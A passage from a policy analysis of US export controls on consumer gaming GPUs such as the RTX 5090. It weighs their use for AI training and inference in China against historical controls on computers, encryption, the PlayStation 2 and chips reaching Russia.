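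These measurements support IAPS's claim about GPT-4. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At 192 trillion operations a second each, about 12,000 RTX 5090s would finish that in 100 days. A model of that size would need far more communication between cards than the Tsinghua model, but even at half the speed, 24,000 cards would finish in the same time. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so matching it is a long way from matching current models.

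The threefold speed penalty looks too low. It is the ratio of an H100's TPP to an RTX 4090's. The H100 is the H200's predecessor and has less memory but the same arithmetic speed. For 16-bit training, Schultheis and Alistarh put the ratio of peak speeds at six. Gaming cards in small groups make up part of that difference because they spend less time waiting. The four RTX 4090s used 67% of their peak speed on a model with 14 billion weights, while Meta reported about 41% for the roughly 16,000 H100s that trained its largest Llama 3 model. On those figures, an H100 did about 3.6 times as much work as an RTX 4090. The ratio would presumably be higher if the gaming cards also had to work in clusters of thousands.

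IAPS expected the penalty to reach five by 2035, but the gap in TPP has widened much faster. The RTX 5090 has 27% more TPP than the RTX 4090, while the B200, a later data-center GPU, has about 2.5 times the performance of the H100, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026). The ratio of the data-center GPU's TPP to that of the leading gaming card therefore doubled in one generation, from three to about six, and it will probably keep growing. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs doubled every 1.43 years. At the rate of improvement from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090, gaming cards would take more than six years to double their TPP.

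### Running finished models

Consumer GPUs trail data-center chips by less when running a finished model than when training one. The chip first processes the user's prompt, which is mostly arithmetic, and then generates the answer one token at a time, at a speed usually limited by memory bandwidth. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Nvidia left the arithmetic speed unchanged in the H200 and improved only its memory, to speed up token generation. The RTX 5090 has three eighths of the H200's memory bandwidth but about a fifth of its 8-bit training speed.

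If a model fits on one card, each card can hold its own copy and serve different users. A thousand cards then do a thousand times the work of one. The cards don't have to be in the same building, so a company could spread them over many small sites.

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that splitting a small model across two cards made it only 1.14 to 1.57 times as fast, although it made room for longer documents. In the same tests, the RTX 5090 was much faster than cheaper cards. Given a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, it began to answer in 0.45 seconds, compared with 5.2 seconds for the RTX 5070 Ti and 9.7 seconds for the RTX 5060 Ti.

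TPP measures arithmetic performance, so it is a poor guide to how fast a card generates text. The original RTX 5090 D has a lower TPP than the RTX 5090 but the same memory and bandwidth, so it generates text almost as fast. A Chinese company that wants to run models can buy the uncontrolled card and lose very little performance.

### AI use of consumer cards in China

The Tsinghua project is good evidence that the controls have led some Chinese researchers to use gaming cards. Luo and colleagues chose the RTX 5090 mainly for its price, but they also explain that policy and cost put Nvidia's newest data-center GPUs out of reach. Yanfu, an investment company, provided computing resources. A university can lawfully receive RTX 5090s under license exception NAC, so none of this implies diversion.

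There is also a trade in converted cards. Reporters from the American hardware channel Gamers Nexus traveled through Hong Kong, Shenzhen and other cities and recorded more than 12 hours of interviews for *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). They found independent repair shops that salvage chips from broken boards and rebuild cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. The shops work openly and see this as ordinary repair work. The reporters also had little trouble finding buyers and sellers of restricted GPUs.

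Other sellers change the cooling. TechPowerUp's *Possible Specs of NVIDIA GeForce "Blackwell" GPU Lineup Leaked* describes RTX 5090s on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Goofish with unofficial blower coolers, which push hot air out of the back of the case so that cards can sit close together. Smaller AI companies and wealthy hobbyists seemed to be buying similar versions of the RTX 5090 D.

Rebuilding a card with extra memory makes it considerably more useful for running models but doesn't change its TPP, the score used in the export rules. The extra memory does not improve the connections between cards. The evidence fits IAPS's judgment that Chinese users run small and moderate AI workloads on gaming cards. Neither outlet describes a cluster of thousands of gaming cards training a large model, and the largest Tsinghua run used 96 cards.

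### A worked example for late 2026

H100-equivalents (H100e) make it easier to compare different chips. One H100e is the peak 8-bit speed of one H100. An RTX 5090 counts as 0.42 H100e at its full 8-bit speed, or 0.21 at the speed it reaches in training.

The second part of ChinaTalk's study, which works from the demand for computing power, includes a dedicated cluster of about 128,000 H100e for training and research. To match it, a Chinese developer would need 302,000 RTX 5090s based on TPP, 384,000 based on IAPS's threefold penalty, or about 605,000 based on peak speed in 8-bit training. The last figure is the most realistic, but even that many cards would be enough only if they spent no more time waiting for one another than the H100s, which is unlikely because their connections are slower.

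At the October 2026 price of roughly $7,000 each, the 605,000 cards would cost $4.2 billion. Schultheis and Alistarh put the price of an H100 at $30,000, so 128,000 of them would cost $3.8 billion. For this purpose, the gaming cards therefore no longer have the price advantage that IAPS described, at least for a buyer who can get both products at American prices. The gaming cards alone would draw about 350 megawatts, compared with 90 for the H100s.

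Buying that many cards would also be hard to hide. The shipment totals do not list the RTX 5090 separately, but if it made up one in fifty of the desktop cards shipped in 2025, about 900,000 were shipped worldwide that year, and the cluster would take two thirds of them.

Running a strong model takes far fewer cards. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025 for anyone to download, has about a trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they occupy about 500 GB.

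1. Sixteen RTX 5090s have 512 GB of memory, just enough for the weights. The cards also need space for the conversations in progress, so a practical system might have three servers with eight cards each. Those 24 cards have 768 GB and would cost about $168,000.
2. The operator gives each card a few of the model's layers. To pass a token from one card to the next, the system sends only several thousand numbers, about 14 kilobytes, which even a slow connection can handle.
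3. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its weights for each token, or 16 GB of data. At 1.8 terabytes a second, reading them takes about 9 milliseconds, which limits a single user to about 110 tokens a second. That is still much faster than anyone reads.

Six H200s could hold the model with memory left over and would run it faster. A company that cannot get H200s could use gaming cards instead and lose only some speed. The 24 cards have a combined TPP of about 161,000, just over 1% of the threshold for data centers that serve Chinese companies. A hundred thousand RTX 5090s could run more than 4,000 copies of the model.

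### Other sources open to Chinese buyers

ChinaTalk estimated the computing power available to China at about 2.8 million H100e in April 2026. The estimate's categories do not include gaming cards. The table adds two hypothetical stocks of RTX 5090s for comparison.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center chips used remotely, abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
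| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Legal imports of data-center chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled data-center chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| 1,000,000 RTX 5090s | 420,000 | 210,000 if used for 8-bit training |
| 100,000 RTX 5090s | 42,000 | 21,000 if used for 8-bit training |

A hundred thousand RTX 5090s would thus add about 1.5% to China's total. A million would add as much as all the data-center chips China has imported legally, or half as much if developers used them for training. Smuggled data-center chips are probably a much bigger problem. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they supplied 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which is even higher than ChinaTalk's estimate. That range spans about three times the computing power that a million RTX 5090s would add.

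IAPS's ceiling of a fifth of domestic production looks reasonable against these figures. A fifth of 904,000 H100e is about 181,000 H100e, or about 427,000 RTX 5090s running at full speed. IAPS also expected Chinese AI chips to perform about as well as high-end consumer GPUs. That was roughly right for Huawei's Ascend 910B, which is equivalent to 0.34 H100e by ChinaTalk's figures, but the later 910C reaches 0.77, nearly twice the RTX 5090.

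Chinese developers still have an incentive to seek foreign chips, despite domestic alternatives. Developers trained more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In a later analysis of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI concluded that better Huawei chips and more Chinese-made memory would not close the gap with Nvidia this decade.

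Licensed imports could make gaming cards largely irrelevant. An RTX 5090 has almost three times the arithmetic speed of the H20, which Nvidia sold in China until 2025, though the H20 was better for running big models. But an H200 has more than twice the RTX 5090's TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that allowing such chips would shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled GPUs from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. IFP, an American think tank, says Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026. Matching their combined TPP would take 4.7 million RTX 5090s.

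Those H200s had not arrived by the spring. The newsletter AI Central reported that Chinese customs officers had been told to block them, and the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed in April that Nvidia had no revenue from H200 sales to China. Smuggled servers were scarce too. Particle.news' *China B300 AI Server Prices Hit $1 Million After Smuggling Crackdown* reported that servers with Nvidia's B300 sold for about 7 million yuan, twice the price in late 2025. That would buy about 140 RTX 5090s at October's US price. If a B300 performs about as well as a B200, those cards would have roughly three times the 8-bit speed of an eight-GPU server, and one and a half times its speed in training. Gaming cards may therefore still offer more computing power for the money in China, though they no longer do in the United States.

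Remote use of chips abroad is the largest source of computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate, and the November 2026 rule now restricts it. The distance between the chips and the engineers should matter little for large training runs, because the chips mostly communicate with one another inside the data center. ChinaTalk, however, doubted that Chinese companies could use this capacity for such runs because of the delay over long distances. If the rule works, it will remove a source that Chinese developers value, and some of the demand may shift to gaming cards.

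### The case for exempting consumer cards

In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask which chips an international agreement would have to cover. Such a guarantee is a security processor, attached to an AI chip, that can prove to outsiders how the owner has used the chip or block forbidden uses. They argue that governments could probably exempt consumer GPUs altogether, provided there are reasonable efforts to make these GPUs less useful for large-scale computing and to stop any one actor from stockpiling them.

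They argue in part that large users would get caught, and they also doubt that enough cards exist for a stockpile to matter. They expect a buyer to become more conspicuous as its share of the market grows. In their view, intelligence agencies and data-center inspectors would notice a government or major company using gaming cards on a large scale, and officials could ask distributors to document where a random sample of cards went.

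Aarne and Petrie accept that small groups could still use gaming cards to run or adapt AI models, but they expect such groups to lack the weights of powerful models, which the guarantees would help protect. If small amounts of computing power proved dangerous, restrictions on new cards would come too late, because nobody could recall the cards already sold. They conclude that the benefits would probably not justify the administrative costs and the harm to trade and access to computing.

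Consumer cards are hard to use for training at large scale, because matching one large cluster would take more than 600,000 RTX 5090s. Buying that many would distort the world market, and running them would require a power supply that is hard to conceal. Using inspections to detect such clusters would require an agreement that does not exist. American inspectors have no general right to enter Chinese data centers, and China has not promised to keep gaming cards out of them. A cluster of 12,000 to 24,000 cards, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, could probably escape notice more easily than one of 600,000.

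Open-weight models weaken the claim that small users would have nothing powerful to run. Anyone can download Kimi K2, and 24 cards are enough to run it. This does not strengthen the case for export controls, because a control would have to be almost perfect to keep 24 cards from a determined buyer.

Cards already sold are a serious obstacle to any control aimed at small users. The RTX 4090 has nearly four fifths of the RTX 5090's TPP, and many RTX 4090s will remain useful for years. Existing cards are less useful to someone who wants tens of thousands, because most belong to individuals and the buyer would have to collect them a few at a time. Buying new cards in bulk from distributors would be much easier.

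## Earlier controls on mass-market computers, encryption and chips

Governments have tried before to control products sold by ordinary shops and dealers. The United States required licenses to export fast computers in the 1990s and encryption products until about 2000, and it eventually dropped most of both controls. Since 2022, the United States and its allies have tried to keep common chips out of Russia. Those controls are still in force, and customs records published in October 2026 suggest that they have worked less well than official trade statistics indicated. Japan's brief control on the PlayStation 2 in 2000 is a smaller case, but it involved a gaming product.

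### Computer speed limits

In the 1990s, US export rules measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like TPP, MTOPS was calculated from the hardware's specifications, so it did not show how fast a machine would run a given program. The first Bush administration defined a supercomputer as anything above 195 MTOPS. Ordinary PCs soon exceeded that limit, and in 1994 the Clinton administration raised it to 1,500.

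From January 1996 the limits varied by destination. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes four tiers of countries. Exporters needed no license for tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, and needed one for tier 2 only above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3, which had 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel, had lower limits, especially for military buyers. Exporters could sell almost no fast computers to tier 4, which included Iran and Iraq.

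| Date | Tier 3 limit, civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit, military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Officials set it by forecasting what computer makers would soon sell in volume. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, but the government expected eight-processor machines with 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so it set the limit at 28,000. It used similar reasoning to raise the limit to 190,000, according to IT World Canada. The administration expected computers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors to be sold in large numbers in early 2002, and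 it concluded that other countries would supply such machines if American firms could not.

Without these increases, the control would soon have covered home computers. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktops in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Many of them would have exceeded the 1996 limit for a civilian buyer in China.

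### Notices, checks and clusters

Congress wrote safeguards on computer exports into law in November 1997, after reports that Russian nuclear weapons laboratories had obtained American computers. An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If the Department of Defense, Energy or State objected in writing within 10 days, the exporter needed a license. Otherwise the sale could go ahead, whereas an exporter using NAC today must wait for a positive answer. The law also required officials to check on computers after delivery, and the president to justify each increase in the MTOPS limit to Congress.

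The notice requirement was slow to change because a higher notification level took effect only 180 days after the president reported it. In August 2000 the license limit rose immediately to 28,000 MTOPS, but exporters still had to give notice for computers above 12,500 MTOPS until February 2001.

McLoughlin and Fergusson report that many critics considered the checks after delivery ineffective. Exporters also had to report the end user of each machine above 2,000 MTOPS, but some named a reseller or distributor instead, so officials could not tell from those reports where the computers were being used.

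A more basic problem was that buyers could link uncontrolled machines into a cluster. Advisers to the Commerce Department reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. That was two and a half times the limit the president set in August 2000. GAO found clusters at an American university and an Indian research center, and concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective. Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos, another nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a vendor's software, operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand.

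MTOPS had become a poor measure even of single machines. It depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and ignored memory delays and the connections between parts. One computer could do twice as much work as another with the same rating.

GAO also criticized the reasons given for each increase. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's August 2000 report discussed only 22. Of the 172, 47 ran on machines with performance between the old civilian limit and the new one. GAO found similar faults in the reasons for the next two increases in *Export Controls* (2001) and *Export Controls* (2002). But GAO's main evidence concerned what buyers could build, and it did not estimate how much military work the clusters had made possible.

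The commercial case for higher limits also had weaknesses. According to GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony based on a September 1998 report, American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in tier 3 countries. Foreign makers also did not appear to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS there without restriction. The better argument for relaxing the limits was that the products had become too common to track.

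The system stayed in place after it had lost most of its practical use. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 requirements. In the 2005 fiscal year the Department of Commerce approved 13 licenses for computers, worth nearly $4.4 million, and denied none for tier 3. A new measure, weighted teraflops, replaced MTOPS in 2006. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president had again not fully addressed the 1997 law's requirements.

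Clustering is just as much a problem for controls on consumer GPUs, since a buyer can combine cards that fall below the TPP threshold. Having few manufacturers does not solve the problem. Intel dominated PC processors in the 1990s much as Nvidia dominates graphics cards now, but the limits on computer exports failed because ordinary machines kept reaching the limits.

Gaming cards are catching up more slowly. At their recent rate of improvement, they would take more than six years to double their TPP, compared with 15 months for the computer limit. Only a few expensive models are above the threshold, so officials can also list them by name. This advantage may not last, because a successor to the RTX 5080 would reach the threshold of 4,800 if it were a third faster, and the control would then cover a cheaper card that more gamers buy.

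### Japan's permit for the PlayStation 2

Sony launched the PlayStation 2 in Japan in March 2000. *Loosened Controls* (Hong, 2000) reports that Japan's trade ministry immediately required an export permit because of the console's encryption technology. In April the ministry added restrictions out of concern that weapons makers could adapt the components. It was particularly worried about missile guidance, in which an operator steers a missile using images from its onboard camera, because the console was unusually good at processing images.

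By then Sony had sold 1.4 million consoles in Japan. The Los Angeles Times article *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License* gave the maximum penalty for exporting without permission as five years in prison or a fine of $18,900. But the rule applied only to exports worth more than 50,000 yen, according to the technology site Make Tech Easier. A console cost 39,800 yen, so a traveler could take one abroad without approval but needed it for two.

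The ministry simplified the procedures within weeks. The trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, explained that the console was "after all, a general-purpose product", according to Widescreen Review's *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (2000). Sony had planned to ship three million consoles each to Europe and the United States in 2000 and 2001. It already had permission to export to both, and company officials told Widescreen Review that the restrictions meant little more than extra paperwork.

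Only one manufacturer needed permission, and it could get it for a whole market at a time, so gamers abroad hardly noticed the control. The same approach could work for Nvidia and its board makers in countries where buyers raise little concern. But permission for a whole market does nothing to stop diversion after the goods arrive, and the control didn't last long enough to show whether it kept any consoles out of weapons. The value limit is also a useful precedent. An exemption for a single card would spare someone who moves abroad with a gaming PC, although smugglers could also use it by sending many couriers with one card each.

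### Mass-market encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. American export rules measured its strength by the length of the key in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 64-bit key takes 256 times as many attempts as trying every 56-bit key.

Until the late 1990s, exporters needed a license for most strong encryption. In December 1998 the Department of Commerce created a license exception for exports of products with keys of up to 56 bits to every country except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Encryption chips and software toolkits still needed a license or a special arrangement, probably because a buyer could build them into other products.

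The rules of January 2000 went much further. A company could export encryption of any strength to any non-government user outside the embargoed countries, after a technical review of the product. It could start shipping 30 days after submitting the product for review, and the rules for mass-market and retail products were even more lenient. Federal Register (2000) also allowed exporters to release much open-source code without any review. The government had to balance the interests of its intelligence and law enforcement agencies against those of online commerce, which needed strong encryption to protect payments. License requirements were also becoming harder to enforce on software that people could download anywhere.

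Under the new system, many products still required reports to the government after export. FindLaw's *Problems Remain with New Rules Liberalizing Export of Software Products* warned that most software developers would struggle to apply the rules without a specialist lawyer, partly because the regulations gave terms such as "retail encryption software" long, complicated definitions.

Later rules removed much of this burden. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2002) extended mass-market treatment to products with keys longer than 64 bits, after a 30-day review. After that review, the seller had no further licensing or reporting duties for the product. In 2010 the agency dropped the 30-day wait and the twice-yearly sales reports for less sensitive products. Companies could instead register with the agency, classify their own products and send in a list once a year.

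There is little public evidence of what the reviews and reports achieved, but officials did estimate some of the costs. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) simplified the rules in October 2008, it expected to cut the paperwork burden by 9%, saving the public about $14,000 a year and the government $5,000. If the 9% applies to both, the whole burden was about $210,000 a year. That seems far too low to include lawyers' fees or sales delayed by a review, so it probably covers only form-filling.

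Reviewing a product once and then letting sellers ship it freely suits mass-market goods. For gaming cards, it would be much easier than NAC but would achieve less. The government learned from an encryption review how a product protected data, which was useful whoever bought it. Officials reviewing the RTX 5090 would mostly learn what is already on Nvidia's data sheet, and nothing about the buyers, who are the main concern.

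The reasons for giving up the encryption licenses apply only partly to GPUs. Anyone could copy an encryption program for free, and programmers in many countries could write their own. Graphics cards are physical goods that can't be copied this way, and very few companies can design or manufacture one as fast as the RTX 5090. The commercial argument applies better to GPUs because, like encryption programs, they have many lawful users and few harmful ones.

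### Common chips in Russian weapons

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and other countries restricted exports of goods that Russia needs for its weapons. They put the most important ones on a Common High Priority List of 50 product types. Tier 1 covers integrated circuits, and lower tiers include wireless equipment, bearings and machine tools.

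Many of the chips are cheap, standard parts that manufacturers ship by the billion for cars, appliances and industrial equipment. As with graphics cards, the manufacturers sell largely through distributors and often do not know the final users. Sellers need a license to export the chips to Russia and must watch for signs of diversion. Since March 2024, EU exporters of goods on the list have also had to ban reexport to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most other countries.

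Russia quickly turned to China for semiconductors. In the last quarter of 2022, $828 million of Russia's $947 million in semiconductor product imports came from China, according to the analysis site Re: Russia. For most components, Russia didn't need a new manufacturer, because Chinese intermediaries could resell Western ones.

In September 2023 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began to examine why the controls were failing, starting with the American manufacturers AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. These companies' products make up more than 40% of the components in Russian weapons, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US authorities investigate Analog Devices, AMD, Intel and Texas Instruments*. The subcommittee's majority staff concluded in *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) that the chips were reaching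 Russia largely through China, according to Defense One's *The big loophole allowing Russia to access US chips?* (2024).

The staff put much of the blame on how manufacturers dealt with distributors. In passages quoted by Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions risk, they described some firms as doing "the bare minimum required by law". These firms made cursory checks on their own customers but avoided responsibility for the distributors' role in diversion. The criticism therefore applied to the law as well as the companies, since a firm could comply and still know little about where its chips went.

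### How much reached Russia, and at what price

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, estimated its imports by adding up what its trading partners reported exporting to it. They found that the value of imported goods on the CHP list had fallen by more than half for an extended period, although the war had increased Russia's need for them. China's share rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%. For processors and some other chips, Hong Kong took over much of the trade that had come from the sanctioning countries, which could mean that Western chips were still reaching Russia by a new route.

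Three months later their institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, compared those statistics with records of individual import transactions. KSE Institute's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026) summarizes the results:

- Russia's total imports of listed goods in 2023 may have equaled or exceeded the pre-war level, before falling in 2024.
- Hong Kong's recorded exports to Russia had more than halved since the invasion, but the true volume may have roughly doubled.
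- The official figures may leave out $5–6 billion of goods from Hong Kong and $6–7 billion from China. Nearly all of China's gap is in microelectronics.
- Microelectronics are the only category in which estimated imports have consistently exceeded pre-war levels.

Risinger and Hilgenstock estimated that their data covered about 97–98% of Russia's imports, which now looks much too high, especially for chips. The controls may well have reduced Russia's imports of other goods, but on the newer evidence they did not reduce the supply of chips below its pre-war level. Russia might have bought even more chips without the controls, since its weapons production grew rapidly, but neither data set can show how many more.

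Recently made chips also still reach Russian weapons. In November 2026, YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) reported that a drone shot down near Kyiv contained American chips dated March 2026. We can't infer volume from one drone, but if the dates are right, the chips went from factory to battlefield in eight months or less.

Prices are another measure of the controls' effect, because a buyer who cannot order directly usually has to pay more. The studies below all find that Russia paid more, but they cover different goods and periods.

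| Study | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia pays China for listed goods, against what China's other customers pay | About 300% more in 2025 |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia pays all suppliers, against the world price | Less than 50% more for most of the war |
| Bank of Finland institute | Median price of sanctioned Chinese goods sold to Russia, 2021 to 2024 | Up 87% |
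| Bank of Finland institute | Average price of controlled goods from 14 countries, 2021 to 2024 | Up 75%; other goods unchanged |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Price index of all Russian imports, first to second quarter of 2022 | Up 15.7% |

Risinger and Hilgenstock calculated a monthly price for each type of good and capped extreme values. They then averaged the markups, weighted by quantity, so cheap goods that sell in large numbers have the most influence. They warn that the results depend heavily on such choices and do not prove that the controls caused the markups. In 2021, Russia already paid China more than other buyers did, perhaps because it ordered better or more expensive versions.

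The Bank of Finland study shows that higher spending does not always mean more goods. By 2024 Russia was spending 76% more on Chinese ball bearings than in 2021 but receiving 13% fewer, as Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reported, so the price per unit had roughly doubled. Fortune (2025) reported from the same study that prices of sanctioned goods from countries other than China rose by only 9%. That is hard to reconcile with the 75% average for 14 countries, unless Chinese goods dominate the average.

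In the French study *Working Around Sanctions*, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) found that countries that had not joined the sanctions fully replaced Russia's lost imports for two thirds of strategic products, the most sensitive goods, compared with one third of all sanctioned products. They attribute the price rise mainly to exporters charging higher margins on sales to Russia, rather than to the cost of roundabout routes.

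The markup seems to have been smallest on the goods that mattered most. Among the tiers of the list, Russia paid the lowest premiums on purchases from China for integrated circuits and wireless equipment, while machine tools cost it about four times what China's other customers paid. This may be because many chips are small, cheap and stocked by many dealers, whereas high-precision machine tools are large, expensive and made by few companies.

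### What the Russian case implies for graphics cards

Top gaming cards share some features with both machine tools and the common chips used in drones. Like machine tools, they are expensive and come from few makers, which should make them easier to control than common chips. They also have serial numbers, and even 10,000 of them take up a lot of warehouse space. But distributors and small shops sell them in much the same way as common chips, and a card fits in a suitcase.

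Russian companies have bought more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products since the invasion, most of it under American and EU sanctions, according to an investigation by the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*. The products came from more than 300 other companies, not directly from Nvidia. These suppliers included firms in the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China, and most of these suppliers made only one delivery. Adding such a firm to a list of restricted companies after its first delivery would achieve little, because another firm will make the next one. Checks have to catch the firm before it delivers, which puts the burden on the distributors that accept new customers.

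The customs data in that report do not show how much of the money was spent on gaming cards. All of it would have bought roughly 50,000 cards at about €2,000 each. That is about one in 900 of the desktop cards shipped in 2025, but 50,000 RTX 5090s would be more than enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4.

Quantity matters more for AI than for drones. A drone needs only a handful of each chip, so a weapons maker can tolerate irregular deliveries and high prices. A developer building a training cluster needs thousands of matching cards at about the same time, and a doubling of the price adds millions of dollars to the cost. A control on consumer GPUs that leaked as badly as the controls on chip exports to Russia could therefore still make large clusters slower and more expensive to build.

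## Choosing which cards to control

The current limit for consumer products, a TPP of 4,800, covers the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090. To tighten the control on gaming cards, BIS could change that limit, use a different measure or list cards by name. The table shows the specifications such rules could use. Nvidia made the three cards with a D in their names for China. The RTX 5060 Ti, which cost $429 at launch, represents the cheaper cards that most gamers buy.

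| Card | TPP | Performance density | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Connection to other cards (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,284 | 8.7 | 24 | 1,008 | 64 |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,708 | 7.7 | 24 | 1,008 | 64 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | 32 | 1,792 | 128 |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 6.3 | 32 | 1,792 | 128 |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 4,750 | 6.3 | 24 | 1,344 | 128 |
| RTX 5080 | 3,602 | 9.5 | 16 | 960 | 128 |
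| RTX 5060 Ti (16 GB) | 1,518 | 8.4 | 16 | 448 | 64 |

### The cards made for China

Export controls on the RTX 4090 took effect on November 17, 2023. About two weeks later, at a defense forum in California, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies not to redesign chips to fit just under a threshold. If such a chip let China do AI work, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day", according to PC Gamer's *US gov fires a warning shot at Nvidia*.

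Nvidia announced the RTX 4090 D before the end of December. It has the same memory and bandwidth as the RTX 4090, but 456 matrix-multiplying circuits instead of 512. That 11% cut brought the TPP below 4,800. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* (2024) cites tests in which the new card was roughly 10% slower in AI work and 5% slower in games. Nvidia had not fully locked the card, so Chinese owners could overclock it (run it faster than its advertised speed) to about the level of an RTX 4090.

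Commerce did not carry out Raimondo's threat against this card. In April 2024 several technology sites reported that a BIS clarification had banned it, but they had misread a limit on whole computers. The government did require licenses for the H20, also made for China, 16 months after the warning.

The RTX 5090 D went on sale in January 2025 alongside the RTX 5090. This time Nvidia limited only the AI calculations, cutting the advertised TOPS by 29%. It left the graphics circuits and memory unchanged, so a gamer would hardly notice the difference.

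In August 2025 Nvidia replaced the RTX 5090 D with the RTX 5090 D V2, which keeps the limit on AI calculations but has 24 GB of memory instead of 32. Nvidia also narrowed the memory bus, the set of wires between the chip and its memory, which reduced bandwidth by a quarter. In *Second best not good enough, says China*, Peddie attributes these cuts to US export controls. But the RTX 5090 D did not break any memory limit in the published rules. Bills in Congress have since proposed a bandwidth limit of 1,400 GB/s, which the RTX 5090 D exceeds and the V2 stays below by 4%. Officials may already have been using that figure in unpublished instructions.

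China then banned the V2 in May 2026, when its customs authority told logistics companies and card makers that it would not approve imports of the card. Nvidia had no advance notice, and the card makers received no explanation. Some analysts guessed that Beijing resented being offered a deliberately weakened card at a flagship price. Peddie finds the ban hard to explain because he considers the V2 unsuitable for serious AI work. That judgment seems too strong, since the card has as much memory as an RTX 4090 and a third more bandwidth.

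Peddie expects Chinese gamers to turn to the RTX 5080, which is still available. He also mentions illegal sales of full RTX 5090s at 91,999 yuan, or around $13,000. China's ban weakens the case for a lower American threshold, because extending the American control to the V2 now would mostly restrict a card that Chinese customs already keeps out.

### Limits on arithmetic speed

A TPP cutoff of 4,000 would catch all three D cards and leave the RTX 5080 10% below the line. Nvidia could respond with a card rated at 3,950, but the rule would still have some effect, because each redesign removes some of the computing power that worries officials. The rule's weakness is that limiting arithmetic hardly slows text generation.

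Overclocking is a smaller problem that BIS could fix. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the control list requires exporters to calculate a chip's speed at the highest value theoretically possible. But for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in computers, BIS has not explained whether this means the base clock speed or the higher boost speed. For graphics cards, BIS could require exporters to use the highest speed the card's own software permits. Nvidia would then have to block overclocking on a card like the RTX 4090 D or leave a larger margin below the threshold.

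A fixed threshold can also catch products by accident. CSET found that 13 of Intel's data-center CPUs appeared to have crossed the thresholds in 3A090 because designers had added circuits for AI. It believes that BIS probably never meant to control them. CSET expected makers to respond by disabling those circuits for the Chinese market, as Intel had done for other reasons on an earlier product.

Performance density let BIS control weaker data-center chips without relying on a TPP cutoff of 1,600 alone. CSET considers that cutoff too broad because it would also have covered gaming chips and discontinued data-center chips. But density is almost useless for ranking gaming cards. The slower RTX 5060 Ti has a higher density than the RTX 5090 D because its chip is so much smaller. A maker can also lower a card's density by throttling it or by using a larger chip than necessary. For example, the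 RTX 5090 D would fall below a density of 5.92 if Nvidia cut its TPP to just under 4,440.

### Limits on memory and connections

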